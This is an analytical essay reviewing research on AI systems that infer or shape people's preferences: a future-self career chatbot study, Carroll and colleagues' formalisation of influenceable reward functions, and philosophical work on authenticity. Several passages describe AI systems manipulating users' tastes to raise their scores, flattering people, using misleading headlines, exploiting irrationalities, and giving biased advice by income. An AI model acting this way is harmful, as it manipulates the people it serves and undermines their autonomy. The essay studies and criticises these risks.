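The results for a single future self are only marginally significant, although the abstract calls them significant. The last row covers participants for whom the AI devised a third option based on their goals and values. For example, it might suggest becoming a bioengineering professor to someone torn between medicine and engineering who had mentioned a passion for teaching. Eight of the 40 people who heard such a suggestion chose it, while one of the 37 people in the control group chose something other than their original two options.

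The control group never heard a third option, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the future self from the effect of a good suggestion, which might have been just as persuasive coming from a friend. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also designed the system to describe how each path could turn out well, which may have made the new option look better than it was. They asked about participants' intentions immediately after conversations of roughly 7 to 10 minutes and didn't check what anyone did later. Participants who changed their minds held their intentions less firmly than those who didn't.

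Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja jako wehikuł czasu. Pokazuje możliwe wersje przyszłości*, a press report on the experiment, quotes the decision researcher Simon van Baal, who thinks such an option could appeal to a person's deep desires or manipulate her into a wrong choice. The eight choices fit either explanation. Some of these people may just have learned about a career that suited what they already wanted. Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish this kind of change from a fundamental one, in which a person's wants change without new information about how to satisfy them. Researchers could again use an altered prediction, introducing some participants to a future self whose new career came from a stranger's questionnaire. If just as many people chose that career, the AI's success would depend little on information about them.

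Advice can also make a stereotype come true. According to Rzeczpospolita, a chatbot in a preliminary study urged hypothetical people with higher incomes to aim high, but told those with lower incomes to take fewer risks and seek short-term stability. If real people followed this advice, later data would show poorer people preferring caution, and a system trained on those data would give the same advice more confidently.

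### Which version of a person to serve

Most alignment methods use one fixed reward function to score everything the system does. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem with a separate reward function for each state of mind a person could be in, and the system's actions can change that state. The same action can then score well under one state's reward function and badly under another's, so the designer has to decide which scores count.

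A two-evening example shows how much that decision matters. Suppose a system fills each of Ana's evenings with either essays or short videos. An evening of essays is now worth 5 to her, and an evening of videos is worth 2. But one evening of videos would permanently change her tastes, making videos worth 10 and essays 1. The table shows the total value of each plan, depending on which of Ana's preferences the system uses.

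| Plan for the two evenings | Preferences at the start of each evening | Preferences she has now | Preferences she ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, then essays | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Essays, then videos | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Videos, then essays | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Videos, then videos | 12 | 4 | 20 |

If the system scores each evening by Ana's preferences at the start of that evening, it should show her videos both times. Compared with essays, videos score 3 points lower on the first evening but 5 points higher on the second because she has become easier to please. Scoring both evenings by the preferences she ends up with favours videos even more, while scoring both by her present preferences favours essays.

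Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble the scoring rules that reward influence. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over a long period counts each click according to what the user wants at that moment. Companies train chatbots on people's judgements of finished answers. People make those judgements after the chatbot has had a chance to persuade them, so this method is closer to using the preferences they end up with. This may be one reason chatbots flatter people. The designers don't have to intend any of this, since a system that is good at raising its score may do so by changing people.

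Always using the person's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem. If the system first learns Ana's preferences after a month of videos, it will keep showing her videos, and if her interest in essays returns, it will have an incentive to steer her away from them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They point out that retraining the system on new data may not help, because she may express the same preference again. Serving initial preferences can also make someone miserable. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served only the ambition would keep encouraging him to write.

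A system that looked only one evening ahead would choose essays both times, because it would not count the later benefit of changing Ana's tastes. But it might use misleading headlines to get a click today, even if they made her trust it less tomorrow. Looking further ahead helps with the headlines but makes things worse with the videos.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. The most cautious, which they propose themselves, allows the system to act only in ways that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no system. If Ana would read essays on both evenings anyway, this objective rules out any videos, and the system is of no use to her. The other seven can all leave some version of the person worse off than if the system didn't exist.

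We can't tell from the numbers alone which objective is right. If the second activity were piano practice instead of videos, it could have the same values, unrewarding on the first evening and a joy after that, but many people would then want the system to encourage Ana. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that a different story about the same mathematical example can make the influence seem desirable. Someone has to judge which changes in a person are legitimate, and that judgment is another normative assumption.

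A system that knows Ana tends to accept descriptions that sound like her may be able to change her values without knowing them well. Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong argued in 2022 that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values, because it can exploit the irrationalities without giving people anything they value. This is a problem for methods that infer preferences by modelling people's mistakes. Such a system might learn that Ben can't refuse dessert once it is on the table long before it learns how much he cares about his health, and it could use the first fact alone to sell him desserts.

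*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) accepts that personalised models could manipulate people or lock in their values, but treats these risks as manageable if the same safety limits apply to every user. These limits might prevent the worst abuses, but they would probably have little effect on Ana's evenings, because neither essays nor videos are dangerous in themselves.

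### Influence that a person can examine

People have always formed preferences with other people's help. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, notes that people choose books, neighbourhoods and careers on other people's recommendations, and that this can help them become who they are. In one of Brown's examples, a mother asks her son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. Her question might change what he wants, but it would probably help him understand himself better.

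Brown discusses two parts of authenticity: acting on desires one endorses and understanding oneself. Current recommenders often fail to support the first because they learn from behaviour that reveals little about what people endorse. A simplified formula that Brown quotes from a social media platform weights the probability that a user will share a post ten times as heavily as the probability that she will like it. The formula also penalises clickbait, but it does not measure whether she wants to be a person who shares the posts she does.

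Brown thinks recommenders can help people understand themselves by prompting them to question who they are. But people can also draw false conclusions about themselves if they don't know why they are seeing something. A woman whose feed fills with videos about divorce might start to wonder about her marriage, even though the videos appeared because of a film she had watched. Brown therefore wants systems that users can control and that explain their recommendations. If Ana learned that the claim about her quiet weekends came from a month when she had flu, she could easily dismiss it.

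The choice blindness experiments suggest that people can examine a false claim about their own views and still accept it. Participants read the altered answers aloud and found reasons to agree with them. An explanation gives Ana something to check, but it also gives her ready-made reasons to accept the claim. As with a drafted advance directive, it would be safer to ask for her own answer first.

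Kanwal and Tran think designers should pay attention to how a person's preferences change over time, because an AI that interacts with people can't avoid influencing them. They want designers to ensure that people's values remain coherent and well informed as they change, that people endorse the changes on reflection, and that the system doesn't manipulate people or leave them less capable.

Endorsement is a weak test by itself, because once Ana has come to love videos, she may be glad of the change. Requiring the earlier Ana's approval as well would strengthen the test, but it would also move towards the cautious rule under which the system could do nothing for her. The other tests are more useful here. For example, someone could check whether Ana had accurate information about the videos and whether she could still concentrate on an essay if she wanted to.

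Kanwal and Tran also cite research showing that making a choice changes people's preferences most often when those preferences are weak or uncertain. A reconstruction is supposed to add preferences of this kind, about options the person has never considered. So the loop is likely to be strongest where Ana is least able to tell whether the system is right.

### Forgetting how to form preferences

Leuenberger would still object if Ana could examine every claim the system made about her. The objection draws on the existentialist view that people have no fixed identity to discover and have to create one through their choices. An AI can describe what someone has been like, but that person has to decide what the description means to them. Someone who always uses an AI to find music, a career or a political candidate they like might eventually forget how to find these without it.

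Leuenberger adds that a bad choice can be useful. A person who moves to a city that makes her unhappy may take up a new hobby there, and a system that always matched her to her existing tastes would have kept her from moving. Leuenberger acknowledges that this is a criticism of how companies build recommenders now, since they could design them to broaden people's tastes.

McCord argued that people who stop exercising choice may lose the judgement they need to reject bad advice. The loop also creates a problem for the system, which has to learn Ana's preferences from somewhere. Nick Bostrom describes a scenario in which people hand over one mental task after another, until they use software that reads their goals and manages their lives accordingly. If most of Ana's goals by then are ones that earlier software attributed to her, the software will fit her perfectly, but nobody will be able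 to tell whether it would have suited the person she might otherwise have become.

People may lose the ability to form preferences, but Leuenberger offers no experimental evidence that they do, and the experiments on false feedback and future selves lasted between a few minutes and about a week.

Leuenberger and Brown disagree more about what an identity is than about what to do. Leuenberger accepts that AI can serve as a mirror and suggest courses of action, as long as the person takes responsibility for what she does. She recommends taking breaks from recommenders, which would also help with the problem of evidence. If Ana spent a month choosing her own evenings and went back to essays, there would be good reason to doubt that she prefers videos. If she kept watching videos, the month would show that the preference had lasted, but not whether she would have formed it without the system.
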